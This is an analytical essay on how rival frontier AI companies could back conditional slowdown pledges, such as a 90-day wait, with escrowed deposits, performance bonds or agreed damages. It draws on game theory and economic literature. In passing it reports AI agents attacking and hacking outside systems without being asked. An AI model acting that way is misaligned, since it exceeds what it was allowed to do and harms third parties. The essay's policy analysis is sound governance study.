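# Bonds, escrow and contractual penalties to back pledges among rival AI companies

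## Pledges that carry no penalty, and three ways to attach one

A conditional pledge is a promise to do or not do something, provided that named rivals do the same. In 2026 the companies that build frontier AI models (the most capable general-purpose systems) came close to making such pledges. Most concerned slowing down, since a company that slows down alone mostly just loses its place to a competitor. A company that broke such a pledge today would lose some reputation and little else. In principle, the companies could change that by putting up a stake, which is whatever a company loses under the agreement if it breaks its pledge. The stake could be a deposit, a guarantor's bond, or a sum that the contract fixes in advance as compensation. No AI company is known to have posted one, so evidence on how stakes work comes largely from economics, contract law and other industries, and some of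 it may not apply well to AI.

### The White House Accord

The most prominent recent promises are in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Donald Trump and executives of six American companies signed on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) point out in *AISN #83*. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI (some reports give the company as SpaceX) and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia.

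The text is about a page long. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four "layers" of controls and audits that each company should set up. The first is internal controls that monitor what the company's models can do and whether they are aligned, meaning that they pursue the aims their developers intended. These controls run during training and after release, and cover cyberattacks as well as biological and chemical threats. An internal team then checks that the controls work, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator repeats the check. Finally, an independent committee of the board of directors receives all the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems they identify. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to work out safety standards.

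These are outright promises, and no company made its controls depend on what the others do. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), a wire report, quotes the signatories as writing that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely" and that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", whether or not a law requires it. The wording also seems to give the companies no claim on one another, so Meta would have no recourse if Google skipped an audit.

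Nothing happens to Google in that case either. According to PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign Safety Pact With No Teeth* (2026), the Accord carries no penalties, and companies need not publish the results of their audits, so a rival could not count on seeing whether a competitor had kept its word. Duball also reports, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, that nobody announced an enforcement mechanism. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026), safety advocates replied that this is not the same as enforceable.

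The promises have since become more precise. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) sets out the deadlines that the White House published on 3 December, which the six companies had accepted after meeting its AI task force. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to hold a meeting of the independent board committee. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline to finish their work. Still, the dates help anyone who might later want to attach money to a promise, because an outsider can find out on 1 January whether a company has hired an auditor. It would be harder to settle whether its controls are "robust", the Accord's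 word for them, because honest experts could disagree.

### What the companies have said about slowing down

A company could meet all of those deadlines without slowing development, because the four layers concern only oversight. The statements about pace came separately, and they vary widely in how firmly they commit the speakers.

Anthropic has promised the most without conditions. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly because AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside systems without being asked to. Anthropic took the first of the essay's three steps alone, giving outside evaluators standing access, much like an employee's, to check whether it keeps its safety commitments. In November, Amodei (2026) added in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part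 2* that Anthropic had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks and would, as an experiment, wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. These promises do not depend on what rivals do, but nothing but Anthropic's word backs them, and Amodei expresses only a hope of formalizing the steps over time.

Anthropic did include a condition in a June 2026 statement, which said it expected that it would slow down or pause if other developers verifiably did so. This comes closest to a conditional pledge, but it is only a forecast, and the company could later explain in good faith that the forecast was wrong. "Verifiably" also means that the other developers would have to let somebody confirm they had slowed down. A pledge that money could secure would need to name those developers, define slowing down, and appoint a person or body to check.

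Endorsements are weaker still, because an executive can agree that the industry should slow down without saying what their own company will do, or when. Axios reported in December 2026, in "AI leaders beg", that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk had all backed Amodei's September call.

Everything beyond this is a proposal. Amodei's second step would have frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". Amodei wrote that some useful forms of such coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. The third step is coordination with authoritarian governments, above all China's. An agreement among American signatories leaves out some of the rivals they worry about. By November the second step had grown into an outline for legislation that included speed limits, such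 as a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model may help build the next one. Amodei still rejected a general halt as "both infeasible and undesirable".

A statute would be the obvious way to attach a penalty to these pledges, but none is close. Duball describes the Accord as a stopgap, with Trump opposed to federal legislation and Congress at an impasse. Amodei and Zuckerberg each called the Accord a start, while Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes Trump's adviser David Sacks as treating it as mission accomplished. Without a statute, the companies could still agree among themselves on a penalty for breaking a pledge.

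### Why a rival's word is hard to rely on

Suppose every leading AI company would rather see all of them slow down than none. Each would still do best if the others slowed down while it carried on, because it could improve its models, attract the customers, researchers and investors who follow the leader, and still get most of the safety benefit of the others' slowdown. Each would do worst if it slowed down while the others carried on. Carrying on therefore looks better to each company whatever it expects the others to do, and each can work out that the others are reasoning the same way. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise without a penalty changes these incentives very little. A stake reduces the gain from breaking the promise, and whether it reduces it enough depends on the size of the stake and the chance that somebody notices the breach.

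The dilemma may be milder than this for some companies. A company that truly fears a catastrophe might prefer to wait if it could be sure the others were waiting too, and Anthropic's June statement describes roughly that preference. Such a company needs assurance more than deterrence. But it cannot see its rivals' motives, and one company that would keep going while the others waited is enough to ruin the arrangement for everyone. Amodei argues that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work without sacrificing commercial advantage, a protection that a company slowing down alone does not have.

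Two things about AI probably make the temptation worse. If, as Amodei believes, models have sharply sped up the development of their successors since about the summer of 2026, a company can use a lead of a few months to get further ahead. A breach would also be harder for rivals to detect, because it would take place on the company's own computers. A factory that exceeds a production quota has to sell the extra goods, which competitors may notice, but a company that uses a model to develop the next one has nothing to sell until much later.

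Reputation already works as a kind of penalty, though it is not a stake in the sense used here, because no agreement sets it. Amodei thinks it is stronger than people suppose. He asks new recruits to Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices made them choose it. Once a few have done so, he writes, the other companies almost always take more interest in that practice. This is a chief executive's account of his own company's influence, so it deserves some discount. It also concerns practices that a company advertises, and a breach can't hurt a company's reputation while it stays secret. On the day of the Accord, Basu notes, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The episode suggests how long outsiders can take to learn what a company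 decided, though it does not prove that competition was the motive.

### A 90-day wait and three ways to back it

Suppose four companies, A, B, C and D, each promise the others that after finishing a model much stronger than their last, they will wait 90 days before using it to help build the next. The promise binds each company only while the other three keep theirs. No such agreement exists. It resembles the 60 to 90 day wait in Amodei's November proposal, but he had in mind a law backed by a government, and these four have only a contract. A then finishes a strong model and, on day 30 of its wait, sets it to writing training code for its successor, while B, C and D keep their promises. The three instruments differ mainly in where the money is on day 30 and in who has to go to court afterwards.

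In escrow, a third party called the custodian holds assets and releases them only on agreed conditions. All four companies pay in before the agreement starts, so A has already handed over its money if it is later accused of breaking its pledge. If the adjudicator (the party that decides whether a company broke its pledge, who may or may not be the custodian) finds against A, the custodian pays out A's deposit as the contract directs. Lawyers call this loss of a stake already handed over forfeiture. B, C and D don't have to sue to collect the money, but A has to sue if it thinks the finding was a false alarm, meaning that it had kept its pledge.

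In a performance bond, a guarantor, or surety, promises to pay B, C and D up to a set sum if A fails to perform. A pays a fee and may have to give the surety some security, but the full sum does not change hands until there is a claim. After day 30 the other three claim on the bond, and they have to sue the surety if it refuses to pay. The surety can normally recover from A whatever it has paid out, so A bears the loss unless A has run out of money, in which case the surety does.

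Liquidated damages, also called agreed damages, need no intermediary. The four companies write into their contract a sum that a company owes the others as compensation if it breaks the pledge. Until then every company keeps its own money, and A still has all of it on day 30. If A refuses to pay, B, C and D must take it to court, where they have to prove the breach but not the size of their losses. The judge may also decide that the sum is a penalty, which in contract law means a sum too large for a court to enforce. This risk hardly arises in ordinary debt collection, and the test for a penalty differs between countries.

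Who has to sue matters a great deal when the promise lasts only 90 days. A lawsuit over A's conduct would almost certainly take longer than that, and by the time of judgment A could have finished the successor model and sold it for a year. Under liquidated damages, the companies that kept their word would have to sue and wait for their money, whereas under escrow A would already have lost its deposit and would have to sue to get it back. A would therefore examine an escrow agreement much more carefully before signing, especially the choice of adjudicator, because a false alarm would cost it money immediately. The embedded evaluators whom Anthropic has let in are one candidate for adjudicator.

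All three instruments also depend on the four companies being legally allowed to make the agreement. Competition law is strict about output restrictions, which are agreements among competitors to produce or release less than they otherwise would. The 90-day promise is not obviously an output restriction, since A could sell its new model to customers throughout the wait and would only have to keep it out of its own research. But the promise is meant to delay the next model, and a competition authority could reasonably call that a restriction too.

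## When a stake makes a promise worth keeping

On day 30 of its 90-day wait, company A can keep waiting or start using its new model to develop the successor. A stake changes that choice only if A expects to lose more by cheating than it would gain. The calculation below assumes that A cares about its average result and can measure all gains and losses on one scale, such as millions of dollars, including things that are hard to price, like a lead over rivals.

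### Keeping the pledge and joining the pact

Let G be A's gain from breaking the pledge while the other three companies keep theirs, and let S be the stake. L is what A expects to lose by breaking the pledge, not counting the stake, such as some of its reputation, or its position if the others retaliate by ending their own wait. The adjudicator punishes a real breach with probability p and raises a false alarm against an honest company with probability q.

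If A breaks the pledge, it can expect G − L − pS. If it keeps the pledge, it can expect −qS, because a false alarm could still cost it the stake. Keeping the pledge pays when −qS is at least G − L − pS, and adding pS to both sides gives

(p − q)S ≥ G − L

The stake's deterrent effect is therefore proportional to p − q, which measures how well the adjudicator tells cheats from honest companies. If q were as high as p, A would be as likely to lose its stake by waiting as by cheating, and no stake would help. If L is already as large as G, A needs no stake.

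In the formula, A keeps all of G even when the adjudicator catches it. An adjudicator who notices within a week and can make A stop helps by both raising p and shrinking G. But G may be larger than it looks if A suspects that a rival is secretly cheating, since A would then be falling behind by waiting.

A also has to want to sign. Let C (a quantity from here on, and no longer one of the four companies) be A's benefit from a pact that everyone keeps, after subtracting the cost of its own wait. A company that means to keep its word still expects to lose qS to false alarms. It also has to do without the money in the meantime. If r is the yearly cost of each dollar it ties up, and the custodian holds the stake for T years, that costs rTS. Joining pays when

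C ≥ (q + rT)S

This compares the pact with no pact, which is the right comparison if one refusal releases everyone. If the other three would go ahead anyway, A could benefit from their slowdown without waiting itself, and C would have to be much larger for A to join.

Together, the two conditions set a lower and an upper limit on the stake:

(G − L)/(p − q) ≤ S ≤ C/(q + rT)

Any stake between the limits makes the pledge worth keeping without making the pact too expensive to join. There may be no such stake, because any stake large enough to deter A from breaking the pledge would also deter it from signing.

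### A worked example

With the illustrative values G = 10, L = 2, p = 0.8, q = 0.05, r = 0.1 and T = 0.5, the stake must be at least 8/0.75, or about 10.7. Each unit of stake costs an honest member 0.05 in expected losses from false alarms and 0.05 in tied-up capital, so C must be at least about 1.07. The table changes one value at a time, and its last column is calculated for a pact assumed to be worth 2 to each member.

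| Case | Smallest stake that deters | Smallest C at that stake | Largest stake a member with C = 2 accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 10.7 | 1.07 | 20 |
| Half the chance of punishing a breach (p = 0.4) | 22.9 | 2.29 | 20 |
| Three times the false alarms (q = 0.15) | 12.3 | 2.46 | 10 |
| Money held for two years (T = 2) | 10.7 | 2.67 | 8 |
| Money held for three months (T = 0.25) | 10.7 | 0.80 | 26.7 |

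Halving p more than doubles the required stake, because p − q falls from 0.75 to 0.35. A member with C = 2 would accept a stake of at most 20, which is no longer enough. The real effect is probably worse, because L also depends on discovery. If L fell from 2 to 1 along with p, the required stake would be 25.7.

Tripling the rate of false alarms barely changes the stake needed to deter violations, but it doubles what each unit of stake costs an honest member, so members would refuse to sign. Holding the money for two years has a similar effect. A short pledge with a prompt refund is therefore much easier to back with money than an open-ended one.

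### Bets, bonds and hostages

The economist Thomas Schelling worked out the basic idea in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960. Schelling (1980) imagines a buyer who values a house at $20,000 but wants the seller to believe that he will pay no more than $16,000. Saying so proves nothing, but he can make an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would then cost him over $21,000, more than the house is worth to him, so his claim becomes true. Schelling also finds that a limited penalty works only above a threshold. In one of his games a player gains 2 by going back on a commitment, so a penalty of less than 2 makes no difference. This is the condition above when the penalty is certain and there are no false alarms or other losses.

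Schelling also noticed that the bet could fail if the seller paid the third party a modest sum to release the buyer. A company that broke a pledge could likewise try to buy off whoever was due to receive its stake, perhaps by offering its rivals early use of the new model if they dropped the claim. Schelling's remedy is to bet with many people, so that buying them all off becomes too much trouble.

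Schelling says promises require an authority that can punish and a way to tell whether punishment is due. The number p combines these requirements and is near zero if either is missing. When nobody can observe the conduct that matters, he suggests basing the agreement on an observable substitute, as an employer does by paying a salesman for sales instead of effort. The four companies might do better with a rule about which computer systems a new model may access than with a rule about "helping" to build its successor.

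He also suggests a cheaper method, which is to split the promise into small steps. If two people each promise a million dollars to the Red Cross on condition that the other gives too, either may be tempted to let the other pay first and then keep his own money. If they give in small alternating instalments, neither ever risks more than one instalment, and the prospect of the remaining ones keeps both paying. In the terms used here, splitting a promise lowers G at each step and raises L. It would suit a 90-day wait if the gain from cheating built up evenly. With AI research it may not, because a short burst of work by a strong model might produce most of the gain.

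*Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and the Compensation of Enforcers* (Becker and Stigler, 1974) takes into account the chance of getting caught. It considers a government whose officials could take bribes. The government knows what a bribe is worth and how likely it is to catch an official who takes one, and it sets pay over two periods. High pay in the second period gives officials something to lose, and it must be higher when detection is less likely. The government can recover the cost of this pay by charging an entrance fee. The fee is in effect a bond: honest officials get it back through their pay, and those caught taking bribes lose it. A stake can therefore deter cheating without leaving honest people worse off, so it need not discourage them from joining.

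*Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle* (Dickens, Katz and colleagues, 1989) models a worker who gains one unit by shirking and forfeits a bond if caught. If the probability of being caught is p, the bond must be at least 1/p to deter shirking. By that reasoning alone, an employer could spend almost nothing on supervision and demand a large enough bond instead. Yet about 7% of American private-sector workers outside farming were supervisors or inspectors in 1983, while bonds that workers pay up front appeared to be quite rare. Dickens and colleagues doubt that false alarms or workers' lack of cash explain much of this. They give more weight to legal limits on penalty clauses and to the damage that harsh punishment does to morale.

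Morale matters less between companies, though the law may matter just as much. Even without legal limits, the joining condition would rule out a huge stake with hardly any checking. A larger stake costs members more unless false alarms never happen and tying up the money costs nothing. If p were 0.1 in the worked example, the stake would have to be 160, and the pact would have to be worth 16 to each member, more than the 10 that a member could gain by cheating.

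A company can reduce the false-alarm part of that cost by selling the right to any money it forfeits, as *Compensating Commitments* (Abramowicz and Ayres, 2010) proposes for commitments in general. The paper gives the example of a dieter who has a 10% chance of losing thirty pounds in a year, or 40% with $10,000 at stake. An investor should pay almost $6,000 for the 60% chance of collecting the $10,000, and the dieter still loses $10,000 by failing. In the worked example, a buyer who was sure that A would keep its word would pay about 0.53 for the right to A's stake, and A would then need a C of only 0.53. A buyer with doubts would pay more, so the price would also give an outside estimate of how likely A was to keep its pledge. The drawback is that the buyer profits if the adjudicator finds against A.

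Something similar happens if forfeited stakes go to the other members. Four companies with the same risk of false alarms would, on average, receive as much from the others' false alarms as they lost to their own. They would also have a reason to accuse each other. Abramowicz and Ayres call an arrangement a mutual commitment bond when each party binds itself because it wants another party bound, as companies that make conditional pledges do.

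Oliver Williamson applied the idea to trade between firms. A firm that builds something useful to only one customer risks losing its investment if that customer leaves. The investment is safer if the customer would also lose something valuable, called a hostage, by leaving. *Credible Commitments* (Williamson, 1983) adds reciprocity to the earlier accounts. It distinguishes credible commitments, which are reciprocal and protect a relationship, from credible threats, which one side makes to get ahead of a rival. The hostage can also compensate the partner harmed by a breach, and a company is more likely to join a pact if it will be compensated when a rival cheats.

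The comparison with AI companies is imperfect. Trading partners already have a relationship worth protecting, and Williamson thinks that efforts to support exchange generally serve efficiency. Rivals who agree to hold back may instead be protecting their profits. Schelling cites a 1929 report on the garment trade, where a price-fixing organisation paid racketeers to punish price-cutters with explosions.

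Money has an advantage over older kinds of hostage because rivals know what it would buy. Schelling points out that a king who sends his daughter to an enemy's court may be unable to convince the enemy that he is fond of her. A deposit reduces this problem, but rivals may still misjudge how much a rich company would mind losing it.

### Changing behaviour and revealing intentions

The stake described so far works by making a breach unprofitable, whatever the company's motives. A stake might also signal to rivals that a company means to keep its word, if only companies that meant to do so were willing to post one. This second effect is much harder to get.

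*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) shows this in a model of two states, one of which is about to gain an overwhelming military advantage from AI. That state is either restrained, and would gain nothing by using the advantage against the other, or aggressive, and would gain a lot. The other state knows how likely each type is but not which one it faces. The leading state first chooses the size of a stake. Its rival sees the stake and decides whether to start a preventive war, which would harm both. If there is no war, the leading state obtains its advantage and decides whether to exploit it.

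Patell and Guest find that a stake a state loses only if it breaks its promise can keep the peace, with both kinds of state showing restraint, if and only if the stake is at least as large as the aggressive state's gain from exploiting its advantage. The threshold is the same whether the state pays after a breach, as with agreed damages, or deposits the money first and gets it back by behaving well, as with escrow. This threshold matches the condition for keeping a pledge when p is 1 and q and L are zero.

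In the basic model, though, the rival learns nothing about intentions from the stake. An aggressive state that refuses to post it gets a war. If it posts the stake, it avoids the war and can then either exploit its advantage and lose the stake or leave the advantage unused, whichever it prefers. It therefore always does better to post the stake, as a restrained state would. Patell and Guest find one exception for stakes of this kind, when the aggressive state would rather fight an early war than leave its advantage unused. A stake at least as large as its gain plus the cost of war can then distinguish it from a restrained state. Money spent regardless of later conduct never distinguishes the two or changes the final decision. The fee a company pays for a performance bond is money of that sort, so any deterrence has to come from what the company would owe after a breach.

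These results depend on the strong assumptions that detection is certain, that there are no false alarms, and that a deposit costs nothing while the custodian holds it. The players in the model are states that fear conquest, whereas a company that distrusts its rival will normally keep developing its own AI. Refusing a stake is therefore less dangerous for a company than for a state in the model, so rivals might learn more from a company's refusal.

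Suppose, in the worked example, that a company expects to win an open race and gains nothing from a pact that everyone keeps, so its C is zero. With a stake of 5, it would join and cheat, and expect to gain 3.75. With a stake of 11, it would lose 1.1 if it joined and kept its word and 1.35 if it joined and cheated, so it would stay out. A company with a C of 2 would join at 11 and keep its word. The larger stake therefore separates the two companies, while the smaller one lets in a member that intends to cheat. A refusal would still be weak evidence of bad intentions, because a company might also decline out of fear of false alarms or on its lawyers' advice.

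Patell and Guest also consider that a government that is restrained today may lose an election or be tempted by its new power. They calculate that the rival would go to war if the chance of such a change exceeded its loss from war divided by its loss from being exploited. That seems too pessimistic when the stake is large enough to deter even an aggressive government, because it would then not matter who was in charge. A stake that changes behaviour is therefore more robust to a change of leader than one that only reveals intentions, and it could still work after a company appointed a new chief executive. However, the stake still has to match the gain from breaking the promise when the temptation arises, and Patell and Guest warn that an amount that looks huge now could seem trivial to a state that powerful AI had enriched.

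### A simulated race with voluntary commitments

In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) simulated what would happen if many developers could choose whether to make a pledge, which neither the formula nor the two-state model shows. In their model, pairs of developers from a population of 100 race over about 100 rounds towards a large prize. In each round, a developer can take safety precautions, which cost money, or skip them and move 1.5 times as fast. Skipping them also risks a disaster that wipes out that developer's winnings. Developers tend to copy whoever is doing well.

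At that speed, the model has three zones, which depend on the risk of disaster. Below about 33%, careless development gives the developers the best joint result, and they choose it. Above about 78%, each developer does better individually by being careful. Between those levels, the developers face a dilemma because the group would do better if everyone were careful, but individuals drift towards carelessness.

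Han and colleagues then let developers commit to safety before the race. The commitment holds only if both sides make it, so it is a conditional pledge in the sense used here. If a developer commits and then cuts corners, either the partner it deceived or an outside institution can punish it. A developer that never commits can cut corners without punishment.

This arrangement did better than punishing every careless developer. In the low-risk zone, where general punishment suppressed risk-taking that is beneficial in the model, developers mostly declined to commit and carried on. In the lower part of the dilemma zone, the most common strategy was to commit, behave safely with a partner who had also committed, and punish a partner who cheated. Sanctions that harmed the punisher nearly as much as the cheat were less effective, and some cheats survived. Weaker institutional sanctions were also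 less effective in the dilemma zone. The main pattern held when Han and colleagues made developers more or less inclined to copy successful strategies.

The simulation supports the idea that voluntary pledges need a sanction and can work with one, but it provides little evidence of how well they would work among real companies. Its figures are illustrative, its races are between two developers at a time, and sanctions never fall on honest developers. It also assumes that a disaster hurts only the developer that caused it, so its finding that low-risk carelessness is beneficial leaves out harm to the public, which matters a great deal for frontier AI.

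The sanction also differs from a stake because it reduces the cheat's speed rather than its bank balance. With a strong sanction, a careless developer slows from 1.5 to 0.5, while a partner who loses little speed by punishing still moves at 0.7. The cheat falls behind and will probably lose the prize, however large it is. A company that forfeits a deposit keeps its lead, so the deposit has to exceed the value of that lead.

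## Deposits held in escrow

A company that breaks its pledge keeps any lead it gains, even if it loses its deposit, but with escrow the money has at least left the company before any dispute starts. Lawyers and bankers arrange escrows all the time, and most of the difficulty for AI companies is in settling a few details.

### From signing to refund

The four companies would probably sign two documents. One would contain the pledge, define what counts as using a model in research, and name the adjudicator. The other would be an agreement with the custodian, who needs no knowledge of AI and only holds, returns or pays out the money on the adjudicator's written instructions.

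The pledge should take effect only once every company has paid its deposit, not at signing. Suppose each of the four companies has to deposit 12, in the units of the earlier worked example, where the smallest stake that deterred a breach was about 10.7. If one deposit is missing at the deadline, the custodian returns the other three and no company has to wait.

Later A finishes its model and tells the adjudicator, which starts the 90-day wait. On day 30 A sets the model to work on the successor, and on day 40 an outside evaluator finds traces of this in A's computer logs. The adjudicator notifies A and the custodian, who may not refund A's deposit or pay it to anyone else until the adjudicator decides. A has, say, 14 days to answer, and the adjudicator has another 21 to decide. If the decision goes against A, the custodian pays out on day 75, 15 days before the wait ends.

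Even if nobody reports a breach, A should not get its deposit back on day 90, because a breach in the last week might take a month or two to discover. Adding a 60-day claims period would move the refund to day 150. A longer period would catch more breaches but tie up the money for longer. If A could earn 10% a year elsewhere, leaving a deposit of 12 in escrow for 150 days without interest would cost it about 0.49. If the custodian buys government securities and passes on a 4% return, the cost falls to about 0.30. The actual cost would be somewhat higher, because A has to pay the deposit before it finishes its model.

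The main advantage of holding deposits in escrow is that nobody has to sue to collect. The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on greenhouse gas emissions, had penalties for countries that missed their targets. But Hovi, Greaker and colleagues (2012), in *A credible compliance enforcement system for the climate regime*, point out that those penalties were not legally binding and that countries faced no punishment for failing to carry them out. Someone who already holds the money only has to resist demands to give it back, which Gerber and Wichardt (2007), in *Providing Public Goods Without Strong Sanctioning Institutions*, consider far easier than collecting fines afterwards. If a company sued to recover its deposit, though, a judge might undo a forfeiture that looked like a penalty.

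Gerber and Wichardt add that depositors can easily carry the burden of proof, so the institution holding the money has little monitoring to do. This works well for a promise to do something, such as cutting emissions or hiring an auditor, but less well for a promise to wait. A would have to prove that it did not use its model, which means keeping complete logs and opening them to the adjudicator. Shifting the burden to A would raise the chance of punishing a real breach, because a company that cheated and had missing records would lose its deposit, but so would an honest company with a gap in its records.

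### Who receives a forfeited deposit

McEvoy (2013), in *Enforcing compliance with international environmental agreements using a deposit-refund system*, requires enforcement to deter breaches and to be credible, meaning that somebody will actually impose it. A deposit can lack credibility even though the custodian already has the money, because the four companies that wrote the contract can rewrite it. If company A commits a breach, it will want its deposit back, and whether its rivals agree depends largely on who would otherwise get the money. The choice of recipient also affects how often companies accuse one another without good cause.

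If A's three rivals share the 12 equally, each gains 4 from a finding against A. This gives them a reason to complain on weak evidence, in addition to the advantage of tying up a competitor in a dispute. But the reward probably also improves detection, because rivals are well placed to hear of a real breach, for instance from people they hire. Making a complainant pay A's costs when the adjudicator rejects the complaint would discourage the weakest accusations.

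Sharing the money also rules out a cheap cash settlement, since A would have to offer its rivals more than 12 in total. But A may be able to offer something worth more to them than it costs A. If early access to the new model is worth 5 to each rival and costs A only 3 in total to provide, all four prefer that deal to the forfeiture. With an 80% chance of punishment, A would then expect to lose 2.4 from the breach instead of 9.6, far less than the 8 it gains after its other losses. A could also promise to overlook its rivals' later breaches, and it would lose nothing until they happened.

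If the custodian destroys the deposit, a rival gains no money from a false accusation. But the rivals also lose nothing by letting A off, so almost any favour from A would persuade them to waive the penalty. Destroying the deposit therefore works only if the companies cannot stop it once the adjudicator has ruled. A smart contract, a blockchain program that holds and releases funds by fixed rules, could ensure this, but somebody would still have to enter whether A had cheated.

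A charity looks better, since it can use the money and does not compete with the depositors. The contract must give the charity its own right to payment, which the companies cannot cancel without its consent. Otherwise the four companies could simply agree to remove its name. A would then have to pay the charity close to 12 for a release, saving very little. If the finding were open to doubt, the charity might accept less, such as 9.6 if it thought it had an 80% chance of winning in court. Its trustees usually have a legal duty to look after its assets, so they would find a token settlement hard to justify. The contract could also divide the money among a dozen charities, applying Schelling's remedy of betting with many people at once.

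That right is worthless if only the four companies can start a complaint, since they could all agree to keep quiet. The adjudicator should therefore be able to open a case on its own evidence, and the charity's right should take effect automatically when the adjudicator finds a breach. If the charity could bring accusations itself, it would be another accuser with money to gain, but it would know much less than a rival company. The charity should not be close to A's owners, because A would then mind the loss less.

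A public treasury also gives the rivals no cash reward for accusing A, and the sum would hardly matter to a large government. The risk is political, because a government buys from AI companies, regulates them and argues with them. It might forgive a favoured company's forfeiture or press the adjudicator to find against one it disliked. If the pact ever included companies from several countries, they would also have to agree on which country's treasury would receive the money.

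The custodian could even keep forfeited deposits. *Refundable Deposits* (Salizzoni, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues, 2026) shows that in its model, discussed below, deterrence does not depend on who receives them, and suggests that they could help to pay for the intermediary. In that model everyone can see what each player did, so the intermediary cannot invent a breach. A custodian that also judged whether AI companies had kept their pledges could invent one, and would gain money by doing so.

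A rule against waiver should not bind the companies to a pledge that no longer makes sense, perhaps because an outside developer has overtaken them all. The contract could let them end the pledge for the future by unanimous vote, but the recipient would keep its right to any deposit already forfeited.

### When to return the deposit, how much to ask for and how to keep it

Patell and Guest discuss a harder case, in which the United States would place assets in escrow with a third party and lose them if it used powerful AI to threaten another country's survival. They consider the idea speculative and raise three difficulties, which apply to companies to varying degrees.

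If the custodian returns the escrowed assets on a fixed date, an aggressive state can behave well until then and attack the day after. Patell and Guest suggest setting the refund well after the depositing country reaches some threshold in AI development, which would give its adversaries a period of relative safety in which to negotiate or catch up. They also suggest depositing something the owner can keep using, so that the escrow never has to end. For example, the United States could house many AI chips in a jurisdiction over which it has little control and run them remotely. If it broke its commitment, the host could seize or destroy them.

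A 90-day wait largely avoids this problem, because the pledge expires and A is then free to use its model. The problem remains for an open-ended pledge, such as a promise never to let a model build its successor without outside evaluation. For public goods that can be built up in steps, Gerber and Wichardt suggest checking contributions every year or month and refunding the deposits each time, so that the same money can back the next step. A company close to a breakthrough could decline to pay in again, but its rivals would see this and could stop waiting too.

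Salizzoni and colleagues study the timing more generally. When two players know which round of a game is the last, neither has a reason to cooperate in it, because no later round is left for retaliation. Both foresee this, so the threat of retaliation in the last round cannot deter defection in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Their remedy lets each player make a deposit after every round. A player who deviates from the agreed course loses the total, and one who keeps to it recovers the total at the end.

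Suppose that in a two-round game each player earns 0.6 per round when both cooperate, 1 by cheating a cooperative partner, and nothing when both cheat. Cheating a cooperative partner in the last round therefore earns 0.4 more than cooperating. If each player deposits 0.4 after the first round, cheating in the second earns 1, while cooperating earns 0.6 plus a refund of 0.4, also 1. A slightly larger deposit makes cooperation strictly better. Salizzoni and colleagues prove that in a game like this no scheme can sustain cooperation with a final stake smaller than the gain from cheating in the last round, however patient the players are and however many rounds they play.

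Collecting a deposit in stages protects the final step of a promise, which Schelling's advice to split the promise into small steps leaves unprotected. It also makes the deposit cheaper. Money paid in early sits idle for longer, so the cheapest scheme collects it as late as it can while still giving players a reason to cooperate. The other deposit schemes that Salizzoni and colleagues review take the whole stake at the start. When the researchers add a safety margin, so that small errors in estimating the payoffs don't undo cooperation, the best scheme collects more of the money early. Companies that feared a rival might leave the pact suddenly would want early payment for the same reason.

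The proof needs an upper limit on what a player can gain from a single deviation, and there may be no such limit for AI companies. If a strong model could speed up all later research, the gain from cheating might jump within a few weeks, and a fund sized to the previous year's gain would be too small to deter it. Salizzoni and colleagues also assume that everyone observes every action, and leave noisy monitoring to later work.

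This is close to Patell and Guest's second difficulty, which is how much to deposit. A sum that is large today may look trivial later, and a sum large enough to deter an aggressive government may be politically impossible. In a footnote, they tentatively suggest raising the deposit as the economy grows, or depositing things that AI will not make more abundant, such as prized historical artefacts. Companies own few such things, but they could agree to top up their deposits as their revenue or market value rose. The top-up would have to be automatic, since a company about to cheat would vote against it.

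The remaining difficulty is that a state that has used powerful AI to overwhelm an adversary might use the same capabilities to take back the assets it deposited. Patell and Guest propose that the custodian destroy the assets as soon as it notices a breach, so that the aggressor would have to strike the custodian and the adversary at the same time. A company could instead sue the custodian, ask a friendly government to put pressure on it, or conceivably use its models to break into the custodian's systems. Quickly paying the money to a charity would have much the same effect as destroying it, because A would find it hard to recover money the charity had already spent. But quick payment would also make a false alarm harder to correct, so A would want time to appeal before the custodian paid.

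### Cash, shares, chips and model weights

Patell and Guest's proposal concerns chips, but a company might deposit other things. The table compares four possible deposits, including model weights, which are the learned numbers that make up a model. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model.

| Deposit | Value to the depositor after its own breakthrough | How easily the custodian can seize it | Harm if someone hacks the custodian |
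|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | Unchanged, so small beside the new gain | Very easily | Loss of the money |
| The company's own shares | Rises with the company | Easily if the custodian already holds them, though a private company's shares are hard to sell | Probably limited, since registrars can correct records |
| Chips in another jurisdiction | Probably rises, until newer chips replace them | Easily for the host government, hardly at all for a custodian without its support | Disrupted computing, and perhaps theft of models running on the chips |
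| Model weights | Falls for old models, very high for the new one | The company can keep a copy, so only disclosure hurts it | Severe and irreversible |

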